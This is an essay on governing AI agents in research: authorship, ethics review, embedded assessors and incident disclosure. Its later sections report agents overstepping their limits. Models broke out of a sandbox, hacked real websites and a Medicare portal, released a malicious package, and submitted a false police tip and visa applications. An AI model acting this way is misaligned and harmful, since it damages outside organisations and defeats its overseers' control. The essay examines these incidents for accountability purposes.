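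Adding human work just so somebody qualifies as an author sounds artificial, although an audit or a repeated experiment would be worth doing anyway. Pennock's simpler approach, in *AI and Responsible Authorship*, treats being an author as less about writing the text than about authorizing the paper as a fair representation of the evidence. A scientist who wrote very little could then be an author, but only after checking enough to vouch for the result. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for governing AI-assisted research, similarly separates taking part in the work from responsibility for authoring it.

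Resnik and colleagues give human authors three duties.

The first is to oversee the agent. Scientists should stay involved throughout the project and treat the agent like a graduate student or postdoctoral researcher, who will make some mistakes and need criticism. One objection is that this defeats the purpose of an agent that can work alone. Proponents of this oversight reply that the pursuit of efficiency should not reduce accountability or rigour, and that agents have already deleted files and shared confidential information. They accept that some routine work, such as dating samples, may eventually need much less supervision.

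The second duty is to disclose what the agent did. Authors should report substantial and deliberate uses, including whether the agent designed or carried out experiments, along with the system's name, model and version. These details can go in the methods section, with more in an appendix. Disclosure helps other scientists judge and repeat the work, and it gives investigators a record if something turns out to be wrong. Resnik and colleagues also suggest giving each agent a tracking number, so people can find other papers that may contain the same kind of error.

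The third duty is to be accountable after publication. Authors have to answer questions, share data and methods, and correct or retract the paper if necessary.

Resnik and colleagues go further and hold scientists responsible for misconduct by their agents, such as fabricating data. They acknowledge that this may seem harsh, because a professor is not usually fully responsible for a student's misconduct. They reply that otherwise nobody would be responsible, which they consider morally indefensible.

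This is a good reason to require someone to answer for the paper, but a weak reason to blame that person. A scientist who checked the data carefully and was still fooled should retract the paper, but has not committed misconduct. The US rules on research misconduct offer a better standard for blame because they cover recklessness as well as deliberate fraud. Resnik and colleagues think using AI to conduct research without reviewing its output would count as reckless. They also want clearer guidance on the line between recklessness and ordinary negligence, which will be hard to draw if a scientist reviewed some of the output but not enough.

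### Can anyone answer for work they cannot check?

*Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research* (Hosseini, Murad and Resnik, 2026), an essay in the *Hastings Center Report*, describes how a responsibility gap could open in science. It compares researchers who rely too much on agents to drivers who crash a Tesla while its driving assistance is on. Machines cannot be accountable, and people who had too little training, did not know the system's limits or could not understand the results would not be fully responsible either.

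Hosseini and Resnik also co-wrote the later review that holds human authors responsible. The two positions are compatible if the responsibility comes from an earlier choice. A researcher who cannot check a result may be unable to prevent an error, but can still decide not to sign the paper. The main exception is a junior researcher who was required to use an agent and given no time to review its work. Most of the blame then belongs to whoever set those conditions.

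Scientists want to check more than an agent's final answer. Ai2, a research institute that develops AI models and scientific tools, interviewed 17 scientists in the natural, applied and social sciences. *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (November 2026) identifies validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency as five dimensions of trust. A correct result may be unusable if the agent opened confidential files to get it, or if nobody can tell how the agent reached its conclusion. Researchers may also need to know which sources the agent left out.

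Ai2 proposes tests based on these concerns. One would check whether an agent reviewing the literature overlooks contradictory evidence, and another would check whether a coding agent opens files outside its scope. Nobody has yet developed these tests with scientists. The interviews were exploratory and do not represent scientific opinion in general, according to EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026). The participants disagreed about what to delegate to AI. One biologist would not use it to generate research ideas, while an anthropologist saw potential in automating routine descriptions of methods and results.

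Two studies provide some evidence on how much scientists follow up on AI output. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study, analysed more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. When the scientists used ChatGPT to carry out research, they asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of requests. They may have checked many of the other answers elsewhere. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI and a substantial demand for checking its output. Some of the time saved could go towards that checking.

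A researcher can sometimes vouch for work that is too long to check completely. Suppose an agent decides which of 5,000 papers belong in a literature review and gets 2% of them wrong. At two minutes a paper, checking them all would take about 167 hours. Checking a random sample of 150 would take five hours and have about a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake.

But a sample is likely to miss a single important mistake. If the agent wrongly left out one large clinical trial that would reverse the review's conclusion, the sample has only a 3% chance of including it. The researcher should also check every excluded paper that could change the result. A person should choose the sample, since the agent might select its best work.

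Sampling helps much less when each step depends on the one before. In such work, the researcher can have the agent produce intermediate results that a person can check separately, much as Cheong and colleagues advise for code.

Hosseini and colleagues worry that agents will prove theorems that are too hard for people to check. Proof-checking software such as Lean can verify every step of such a proof, so people can have excellent grounds for relying on it even if they do not understand it. The author then mainly has to make sure that the formal statement means what the paper says it means.

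Most research has no equivalent of Lean. If an agent builds a model of a disease that nobody understands, researchers can test its predictions on new patients' data. They can vouch for how accurate those predictions were, but not for the model's explanation of the disease. The paper should claim only what they tested. Hosseini and colleagues suggest labelling AI-generated knowledge as provisional, as scientists already do with preprints. This is reasonable if the main risk is that other scientists waste some time, but not enough if a hospital might act on the result.

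If nobody can check an agent's work even indirectly, the researchers should not present it as a finding or let decisions about other people depend on it. Matthias would object that some machines are useful because no expert is available to check them, such as a program that diagnoses lung cancer in a remote village. The objection is serious when a patient cannot wait for a pathologist, but most research can wait until someone finds a way to test the result.

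It is best to ask whether anyone can check the work before the agent starts, while the team can still choose a smaller task or require better records. The team also needs people who know how to check it. Hosseini and colleagues warn that researchers who delegate too much may lose the skills they need to verify results, and they suggest keeping some entry-level tasks partly manual. One early-career biologist told Ai2 that they limited their use of AI while learning skills they hoped to teach future students.

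Hosseini and colleagues also suggest appointing an "AI guarantor", a member of the team who takes responsibility for the AI-assisted work. This would make it clear who is accountable, but a guarantor without power would be another crumple zone. The guarantor needs enough time and expertise to check the work, and the authority to hold back the paper.

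## Who reviews the research, and does review change it?

An experiment on an AI agent may pass through a university ethics board, a funder, a company committee, an outside assessor and a conference, or through none of them. These bodies see different documents at different times, and some can only give advice.

Suppose the team behind the bicycle study, in which an agent asks 200 small shops for their best price, wants to use a model its developer has not yet released. The team applies for a grant and plans to submit its paper to NeurIPS.

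| Reviewer | What it sees | When it looks | Can it stop the study? |
|---|---|---|---|
| University board | The procedure and anything participants will read | Before data collection | Yes, if the shops' staff count as human subjects |
| Funder | The proposal and the applicants' own account of its risks | Before it releases the grant | It can withhold the money, but the team may find other funds |
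| Company committee | Whatever the developer's rules require | Ideally before the team gets the model | Yes, if it can refuse access |
| Outside assessor | Whatever the developer has agreed to show | Depends on the agreement | Probably not |
| Conference | The finished paper | After the experiment | No, but it can reject the paper |

An American university board (IRB) can approve a study, reject it or require changes, but Stanford University's *Q&A* explains that the board considers only the effects on individuals in the study. The board would first have to decide whether shop assistants are human subjects, the same question that left Linux's reviewers unprotected. If the assistants are human subjects, the team cannot start without approval and must go back to the board whenever the design changes. This is awkward with an agent, which may change its approach during a run. The team could instead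 ask the board to approve limits, such as whom the agent may contact and what it may offer.

Under the Common Rule, boards should also disregard "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". According to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, boards generally take this to mean they should not review risks to society. But the clause is narrower than that. It would exclude the risk that haggling agents eventually ruin small shops, but not the immediate loss to a shop that turns a customer away because the agent has agreed to a price.

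Funders often rely on applicants to identify ethical issues. Under Horizon 2020, the EU's previous research programme, applicants listed the issues in their own proposals, as *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes. If a proposal raised no immediate issue, staff generally checked whether it needed screening. Two or more outside experts screened the proposals that needed it, and serious cases got a fuller assessment. A team that thinks of its agent as just software might declare no ethical issues, even if the agent writes to people.

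The US National Science Foundation (NSF) judges proposals partly on their "broader impacts". *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that funders' criteria tend to cover only benefits, so applicants have little reason to mention possible harms. In 2024 the NSF asked for ideas on adding ethical, social, safety and security considerations to its reviews, according to COGR's *Response to NSF RFI on CHIPS and Science Act, Section 10343* (2024).

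A company committee doesn't have to follow the Common Rule's definition of a human subject. Since 2013, Microsoft Research has run an ethics review programme that also considers effects on communities and societies. A committee like this could ask about the shops straight away. Its weakness is that the company appoints its members and decides how much power they have.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

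In 2020 Stanford University created the Ethics and Society Review (ESR) to cover some of the risks that institutional review boards (IRBs) leave out. Most AI research at Stanford went ahead without any IRB review. The university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) funds AI research and releases a grant only when the researchers have completed the ESR. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) explain in *ESR* that they chose funding because it is one of the few points where a university has leverage.

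Applicants write a short statement about the risks their project poses to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They then propose principles for reducing those risks and say how their design applies them. Bernstein and colleagues added this second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and argue that it was unlikely.

HAI first selects proposals on scientific merit and sends only the selected ones to the ESR's panel, whose members come from departments such as computer science, philosophy, medicine and history. At least two members read each proposal, one from its own field and one from another. They write comments and score their concern from 1 to 5. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals and decides which applicants have to respond. It can recommend against funding, but HAI makes the final decision.

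In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It sent back all six large proposals and ten of the 35 for seed grants (small grants for early work), or 39% of the total. Three of the seed projects went through more than one round. The panel eventually supported all 41. For 26 of the seed proposals, panellists raised at least one issue that the applicants had not mentioned.

The resulting commitments varied in substance. A team building AI tutors had to explain how it would avoid replacing teachers or neglecting the students most likely to drop out. It agreed to design for classrooms with a teacher present and to test the system with diverse groups of students. Another team, working on sensors that detect stress in the workplace, had said little beyond promising to take privacy seriously. After a meeting and further correspondence, the panel accepted the team's promise to explain the sensors'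 privacy protections in every paper. Those explanations might influence other engineers, but employers who want to spy on staff could ignore them.

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the leaders of the 35 seed projects, and researchers from 23 replied. Of these respondents, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design (95% confidence interval: 37% to 77%). All were willing to submit to the review again, although 37% of those whose proposals had passed straight through would do so only if required.

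The interviews give weaker evidence that review changes research. Only four of the 16 researchers could name something they had changed, and one of them was considering rebuilding the whole project around privacy. Another six thought the review would shape their work but were at too early a stage to name a change. Five reported no change, and the last had already collected the data the panel was asking about.

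It's also hard to know what these researchers would have done without the review, because nobody had asked about their plans beforehand. A few had applied to HAI partly because of the ESR, so they may have been unusually interested in ethics. The people who designed the review also evaluated it, though they brought in outside interviewers.

By November 2024 the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals for over $67 million of research, according to Stanford HAI (2024). Bias came up in 80% of the projects and deliberate misuse in 61%. In one case, researchers planned an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, and realised while writing their statement that someone could use it to find poisons. The panel asked for stronger safeguards than they had proposed. The researchers consulted policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, decided that the existing guidance was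 inadequate and asked the ESR for help. The ESR then began to develop a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, which offers about 25 grants of up to $75,000 each, still requires a one-page Ethics and Society Review (ESR) statement. The ESR panel's recommendations are now one of the published selection criteria.

The ESR may leave a gap in the review of agent experiments. Bernstein and colleagues regard risks to research participants as the IRB's job, and they changed their instructions to discourage applicants from writing about those risks. Both the IRB and the ESR could then miss a shop assistant whom an agent contacts but the IRB doesn't count as a participant. A careful ESR panel would probably notice, since it also considers people whom a project affects indirectly. But it would be safer to tell applicants to include anyone the agent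 may contact during the study.

### NeurIPS, from impact statements to a checklist

In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering possible harms as well as benefits. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers.

The median statement was 138 words long, and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, was 4,337. About 10% of the papers effectively opted out, some with just the words "Not applicable". Opting out was most common in theoretical work (25%) and rare in applied work (2%), which is reasonable because NeurIPS had said very theoretical papers could do so.

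Authors also wrote more about benefits than harms. On average, a statement contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative". Synonyms of "strength" (1.3) were about twice as common as synonyms of "limitation" (0.6). Counting words is crude, because a sentence denying any negative impact still contains the word "negative".

*Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) surveyed researchers about the new requirement to write a broader impact statement. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) summarises the results: the 50 respondents tended to see the statement as a "burden", and most had spent less than two hours on it. That may be enough time for a paper on optimisation theory, but it isn't much for a team about to give an agent an email account.

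Ashurst and colleagues did find authors who had used the statement to examine ethical problems thoroughly. They thought thin guidance and authors' incentives to play down harms had weakened the requirement. It also lasted only one year, so they did not think the results showed its full potential.

The NeurIPS organisers replaced the compulsory section with a checklist in 2021, saying that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. NeurIPS (2026) still requires a checklist, which covers research ethics and societal impact as well as topics such as reproducibility. Authors should consider possible harms but can discuss them anywhere in the paper.

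NeurIPS also has a second round of review for papers that raise ethical concerns. Each ethics reviewer takes up to five papers, comments on their risks and suggests ways to reduce them. Only the programme committee decides whether to accept a paper. NeurIPS says the process is not punitive and that the committee rejects papers only rarely, for gross violations of the conference's code. In past cases it gave the authors guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit.

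The main ethics review for NeurIPS 2026 ran from July 6 to July 20. By then the bicycle team's agent would have finished emailing the shops. The conference's rules could still affect how the team behaves if the team knows them in advance. NeurIPS can investigate a breach even after publication, and its penalties include withdrawing the paper and informing the authors' institutions.

### What authors change after an ethics flag

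NeurIPS keeps ethics reviews private unless an accepted paper's authors choose to publish theirs, so outsiders can't easily tell what the reviews achieve. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) publishes all its submissions and reviews, including those of rejected papers. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) used these records to study what authors do after a reviewer flags their paper for ethics review.

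Nishi and colleagues found 2,498 flagged ICLR submissions, with the yearly number rising from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. They searched for later versions of the 1,857 papers that had been rejected or withdrawn. They found 446 and compared each with the original, looking for changes that addressed the flagged concern.

| What changed in the later version | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
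| Mainly the wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

Some of the changes in the 76 papers were worthwhile. Authors obtained consent or ethics board approval, removed information that identified people, added safety evaluations or restricted access to their data.

Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made partial concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them from the next version. Usually only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, so the authors could reasonably hope the next conference's reviewers wouldn't mention it.

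Only three of the 25 invited authors agreed to an interview. One compared peer review to a "coin flip". Another had recruited 5,000 people to relabel the data but still described the main criticism as being about presentation. This suggests that authors may change their research substantially without thinking of the change as an ethical improvement.

The 17% figure could understate or overstate how much review changes research. It leaves out the other 641 flagged papers, whose authors may have made changes to get them accepted, and any projects that researchers abandoned because of a flag. But some of the 76 changes probably had other causes, and there was no comparison group of unflagged papers. Some flags must also have been mistaken, in which case the authors were right to change nothing.

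Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors confidentially tell the next conference about earlier ethics flags, so that an independent ethics reviewer can check whether the problem remains. They also propose an ethics submission before the full paper. Disclosure would do little to protect the shops in the bicycle study, which would already have received the emails. An early submission could protect them but would add work and delay to every project. Conferences could limit early submissions to studies in which a system contacts or affects outsiders.

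### Assessors inside AI companies

AI companies run many experiments on agents without review by a university board. Until recently, outside assessors mostly tested the models themselves. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. *Scheming research*, published by the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that Apollo assessed GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage in July 2026. Such tests don't establish whether the developer's own sandboxes are secure. Later that month, OpenAI disclosed that the same model had helped break out of one of the company's sandboxes.

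METR, the non-profit evaluator whose request for transcripts led Anthropic to find a fourth incident, had already begun examining companies' internal practices. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. A METR staff member also spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

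In autumn 2026, two companies agreed to longer arrangements. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access like that of employees. OpenAI described agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
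| Access | Six people with employee-like access | Each organisation works within an agreed scope |
| Freedom to publish | Anthropic cannot veto reports but can require narrow redactions | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Power to stop an experiment | None announced | None announced |

METR's broad access at Anthropic should make it easier to find problems that nobody thought to put in an agreement. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI uses four organisations, so it depends less on any one assessor's judgment, but a problem could go unnoticed if it is outside all four scopes.

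Some redaction is reasonable because a full report could expose a security weakness, but readers need to know whether the missing material matters. METR's report on the four companies states that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. For an earlier review of part of an Anthropic risk report, METR had seen a draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages that Anthropic kept out of the public version. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) tries to indicate where its conclusions depend on evidence that the public can't see.

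Delays could be a more serious problem for agent experiments. If an assessor finds that a sandbox is open to the internet, the company needs to act that day to protect the people at risk, and a report months later will not help them. The assessor can warn the company privately, but someone at the company still has to decide to stop the experiment.

Anthropic compared the METR staff to resident bank examiners. The comparison fits their access better than their power, because a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order a bank to change its conduct. METR has to rely on persuasion and on what it can publish, which may still have some effect. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its risk report, which is easier than redesigning an experiment, and promised a further review if the changes materially affected METR's opinions.

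A company that invites assessors in can choose lenient ones or decline to renew an agreement, so an assessor that wants to keep its access has a reason to be lenient. Publishing the terms in advance helps because outsiders can then see when a company changes them. It would help more if assessors could order a pause in narrowly defined cases, such as when an agent has reached a real outsider and the company cannot show that the agent has stopped.

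### Does reading a code change decisions?

Review would matter less if knowing the rules were enough to make researchers behave well. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether a code of ethics can have this effect. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as a lead developer.

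The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The other read that the ACM's code of ethics was the backbone, saw a short version of the code and could open the full text. Everyone then considered 11 cases, many based on questions programmers had posted online. One case was about taking code home on a personal drive, and another was about software that cheats an inspection. For each, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

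Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 cases, for students or for professionals. The result was the same when McNamara and colleagues counted only the students who had spent time on the background material or opened the full code.

The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. It had only 49 professionals in one group and 56 in the other, and testing 11 cases calls for a stricter standard of evidence in each. It would probably miss a real difference of less than about 25 percentage points. In one case about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who had seen the code chose the first action, compared with 50% of those who had not. This difference could be due to chance, but it would be a large effect if it were real.

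The comparison group had also read that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment tested whether the ACM's code adds anything to a general reminder. That is a harder test than comparing the code with no reminder. The experiment also measured only what people said they would do, and a developer with a deadline and an impatient manager might act differently.

In the study by McNamara and colleagues, 19 students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to pass emissions tests that they would have failed on the road. None of the 19 said they would write the cheating software, while some of the other students said they would. The study did not assign students to hear about the scandal, so those who knew of it may have differed in other ways. Still, an account of an agent that attacked a real company might influence a researcher more than a rule about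 scope.

McNamara and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code, and others that found no significant effect. Codes also give a reviewer something to enforce and an employee a reason to refuse an order. The McNamara experiment tested neither of these uses, so it does not show that codes are useless.

### Is review slow or cosmetic?

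Bioethics Today's *Looking Beyond the IRB* warns that reviewing hundreds or thousands of proposals takes a great deal of labour and can delay grants. Review may also become a perfunctory checklist, since the easiest way to speed it up is to ask less.

At Stanford, the exchange between panel and researchers takes one to two weeks, which is short for a year-long project but long for a company that wants to test a model before releasing it. Bernstein and colleagues estimate that initial screening by staff could halve the number of proposals professors have to read. A board could also approve a type of agent experiment once, with fixed limits on contact and tools, and individually review only the studies that exceed those limits.

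There is more evidence for the charge that review is cosmetic. Many NeurIPS authors wrote only a brief statement, and most of the resubmitted ICLR papers kept the methods that a reviewer had questioned. The Zurich team that posted AI-generated comments on Reddit did not follow its ethics committee's advice. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) argue in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* that ethics has become a "tick box" exercise for some researchers, something to get through before the real work begins.

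Review sometimes changes research. Four of the Stanford interviewees could name something they had changed, and 76 of the ICLR papers had new methods or procedures. Both groups are minorities, but many of the Stanford projects carried little risk and needed no change.

Comparing Stanford's 58% with ICLR's 17% does not show that early review works better, because the first figure is what researchers said about themselves and the second is what other people found in their papers. A fairer figure for Stanford is the four interviewees out of 16, or 25%, but with so few people the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 52%, which includes 17%. The two groups also differ, since every ICLR paper had been flagged and most of the Stanford proposals had raised little concern.

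The better argument for reviewing agent experiments early is that a reviewer can stop the team from emailing the shops only by reading the plan before the emails go out. A reviewer who first sees the finished paper can only improve how it describes them. This argument doesn't depend on these percentages.

A funder could measure the effect of early review with a randomised trial. It could give half its applicants the panel's comments before they write their detailed protocol and the other half afterwards, then have independent readers compare the protocols. Both groups would get the comments before any experiment began, so nobody would lose protection. Such trials are practical, because NeurIPS already runs randomised experiments on its own review process, with IRB approval.

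Dawson and colleagues want boards to also review studies after they finish. This suits research on agents particularly well because a team can keep a transcript of every run, whereas few boards could watch a psychologist talk to hundreds of participants. In the bicycle study, a board member could read 20 randomly chosen conversations in an afternoon and check whether the agent had posed as a person, invented a rival offer or agreed to buy a bicycle.

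## What must researchers report, and what may they withhold?

Researchers reading old transcripts sometimes find an incident that nobody noticed at the time, and they have to decide whom to tell, how soon and in how much detail. They may owe information to the people affected, the authorities, other researchers and the public, and these groups need different things.

People whose systems an agent entered need to know quickly what it accessed or changed, so they can change passwords and save their logs. Authorities need enough detail to see whether the same thing is happening at several companies and whether anyone broke the law. Other researchers usually don't need the victim's name, but they do need the technical cause so they can look for it in their own tests. The public has an interest in whether an organisation should be running such tests at all, but public disclosure can usually wait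 until the people affected have had a chance to protect themselves.

Telling other researchers has already proved useful. OpenAI's July 21 disclosure led Anthropic to search its own tests, and Anthropic then urged other laboratories to do the same. On August 4, OpenAI disclosed a case that Irregular had found, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). OpenAI's models had internet access by mistake and broke into a real website with the same name as their fictional target, much as Claude Opus 4.7 had done.

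### How long four disclosures took

Two later incidents involved public bodies. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates, taken from papers tabled in parliament. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, but the agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings and left a small test file on the server.

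On July 18 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. The agent filled in the tip form as if it might have information about a case, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

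The table compares these cases with the incidents Anthropic reported in July and the UK AISI test.

| Incident | Event to discovery | Discovery to telling those affected | Telling them to publication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's July incidents (earliest case) | 3 to 4 months | 3 days | 3 days | 3 to 4 months |
| UK AISI's hacking test | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | At most 34 days |
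| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | At most 54 days | At least 29 days | About 14 days | About 97 days |
| Claude's false tip to Philadelphia police | Unclear | Unclear, but 81 days after the event | 2 days | 83 days |

Anthropic moved quickly only once it had started looking. Its earliest July case took about as long to become public as the Medicare breach. After discovery, however, Anthropic took six days to tell the companies and publish, while OpenAI and the Australian government together took about six weeks.

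Anthropic could move quickly because it knew from OpenAI's disclosure what to look for, and because it did not wait for a full explanation. It contacted the three companies on the first working day after it had identified the incidents, and published while it was still trying to reach one of them. But *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Anthropic had relied on a quick search by AI agents, partly because it wanted to disclose soon, and that this search missed the fourth incident. Anthropic's first account of the causes also needed correcting. Mistakes like these are acceptable in an early report if the organisation corrects them publicly, as Anthropic did.

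Security monitoring had alerted UK AISI to the problem, so the institute did not have to search old transcripts. Mythos 5 had contacted strangers through GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and GitHub helped the institute find and notify them and remove what the agent had left behind. Researchers who know a stranger only by a username may need this kind of help.

### Complaints and explanations

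The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on September 10.

Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) summarises OpenAI's explanation that it had wanted to complete its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account. OpenAI accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. It apologised for both the incident and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, then appeared before a parliamentary inquiry, where the company conceded that it had botched its handling of the incident, according to The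 Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

An incomplete investigation is a poor reason to delay the first message. An agency can start checking its logs as soon as it knows that an agent has been in its systems, and the details can follow. Similarly, European data protection law normally gives an organisation 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to notify the regulator, and allows it to supply further information in stages.

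The Australian side lost time too. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, so nobody read the message for almost 36 hours. The agency did not confirm the weakness until September 15, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived. A phone call to the agency's head of security would probably have saved several days. Albanese later said OpenAI had been constructive and open since the breach became public, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

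Philadelphia's police complained that Anthropic went months without telling them about a false tip submitted by one of its AI models (Landymore, 2026, *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*). In a statement, the police pointed out that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families, and called on technology companies to prevent their systems from sending false information to the police.

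Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip and several other incidents. Anthropic judged that they had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the hacking incidents. That may be right, but the organisation that ran the test is badly placed to judge how much an incident matters to others. Without asking, Anthropic could not know whether a detective had spent a week on the tip.

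The police complaint is also consistent with two different failures. Anthropic may have found the tip only in October because its monitoring was slow, or it may have found the tip in August and been slow to tell the police. Incident reports should therefore always give the date of discovery.

### Reporting to governments

On October 8, Anthropic told the US State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form, one in May and 19 in August. The department had processed none of them. The next day, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, announced that AI companies must disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, reports that the task force called this a national security obligation. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI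 directive sparks questions*, reports that the visa applications prompted the requirement.

The task force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but its statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement. In November it urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*.

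A sensible argument for leniency is that a company that expects a fine for every incident it reports has a reason not to search its old transcripts, and such searches uncovered most of these incidents. But leniency could also let a careless company escape the consequences by reporting promptly. Governments could reduce that risk by lowering fines for companies that report quickly while leaving victims free to claim compensation.

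Reports to a government may stay secret, so they do not replace public ones. The OECD keeps a public register of AI incidents, compiled from news articles. Its entry on the July cases, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, is AI-generated. It attributes the cases to misconfigured test environments, although Anthropic has since blamed its models as well. The register is useful for counting incidents, but it cannot include unpublished ones.

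### Coordinated disclosure

Computer security researchers have long practiced coordinated disclosure, in which someone who finds a software flaw tells the maker privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, has typically allowed 90 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw. The deadline is a compromise, since the finder usually wants to publish and the maker would often prefer to say nothing.

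The Medicare email reported a "security vulnerability" and offered supporting evidence, as an outside researcher might. But OpenAI was reporting a break-in by its own agent, not the exploitable weakness that an outside researcher normally reports. The agency needed to treat the email as news of an intrusion, and sending it to a public inbox made that less likely.

Coordinated disclosure also assumes that the flaw is in the recipient's software. The Medicare portal had a weakness that Services Australia could repair, but only OpenAI could change the agent's behaviour. The Philadelphia police had nothing to fix, because their website was meant to let anyone send a tip. If Anthropic had waited to publish until it had retrained its model, other users of the model would have had no warning in the meantime.

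The affected organisation may also not know that anything happened. Neither of the two companies Anthropic reached in July had noticed the intrusion. A software maker can wait for a report because it will have to fix the flaw eventually, but a company with an unnoticed intruder may delete the logs that show what the intruder took.

Disclosure deadlines are also harder to enforce for agent incidents. In ordinary coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw can publish it if the maker delays. After an agent incident, the laboratory may be the only party that knows about it, and it also has the most to lose from publicity.

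A better rule would set a separate deadline for each audience. A laboratory could contact the affected organisation within three days of discovery, through a named security officer, and tell the relevant authority at the same time. Within two weeks, it could send other laboratories the technical cause without naming the organisation. It could publish once the organisation has repaired any weakness, or after 90 days at the latest unless an independent body agrees to an extension.

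### Reasons for withholding, and their costs

Researchers have three good reasons to withhold part of an incident report or a research result: the victims' security, people's privacy, and dual use, meaning that a result can be used for harm as well as good.

Anthropic relied mainly on the first of these in October. It named none of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and it gave less detail about each case for the same reason. One of its categories was "submitting a sensitive form on a real website", and few readers would have guessed that such a form could be a tip about a murder. The public learned more because the police and the State Department made their own public statements.

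The need to protect a victim's security usually ends once the victim has fixed the weakness, so an organisation that withholds details for this reason should say when it will review the decision. Privacy can justify withholding details for longer. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had read someone's personal information, which publishing a complete transcript would reveal. Researchers can usually remove such details and publish the rest.

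In July Anthropic promised to publish one lightly redacted transcript, from the run in which Mythos 5 released a malicious package. To protect the affected companies, it withheld the others, including those from the incident with the most serious impact, Opus 4.7's attack on a real company. It planned to let METR see all the transcripts.

Withholding transcripts makes it harder for outsiders to check a company's account. Readers of Anthropic's July summary, for example, could not test its claim about Claude's beliefs, which the company withdrew in September. With a transcript, other researchers can look for evidence against the company's explanation, or replay the run with small changes, as Anthropic did. Anthropic released a transcript with its September assessment so that others could build on its analysis.

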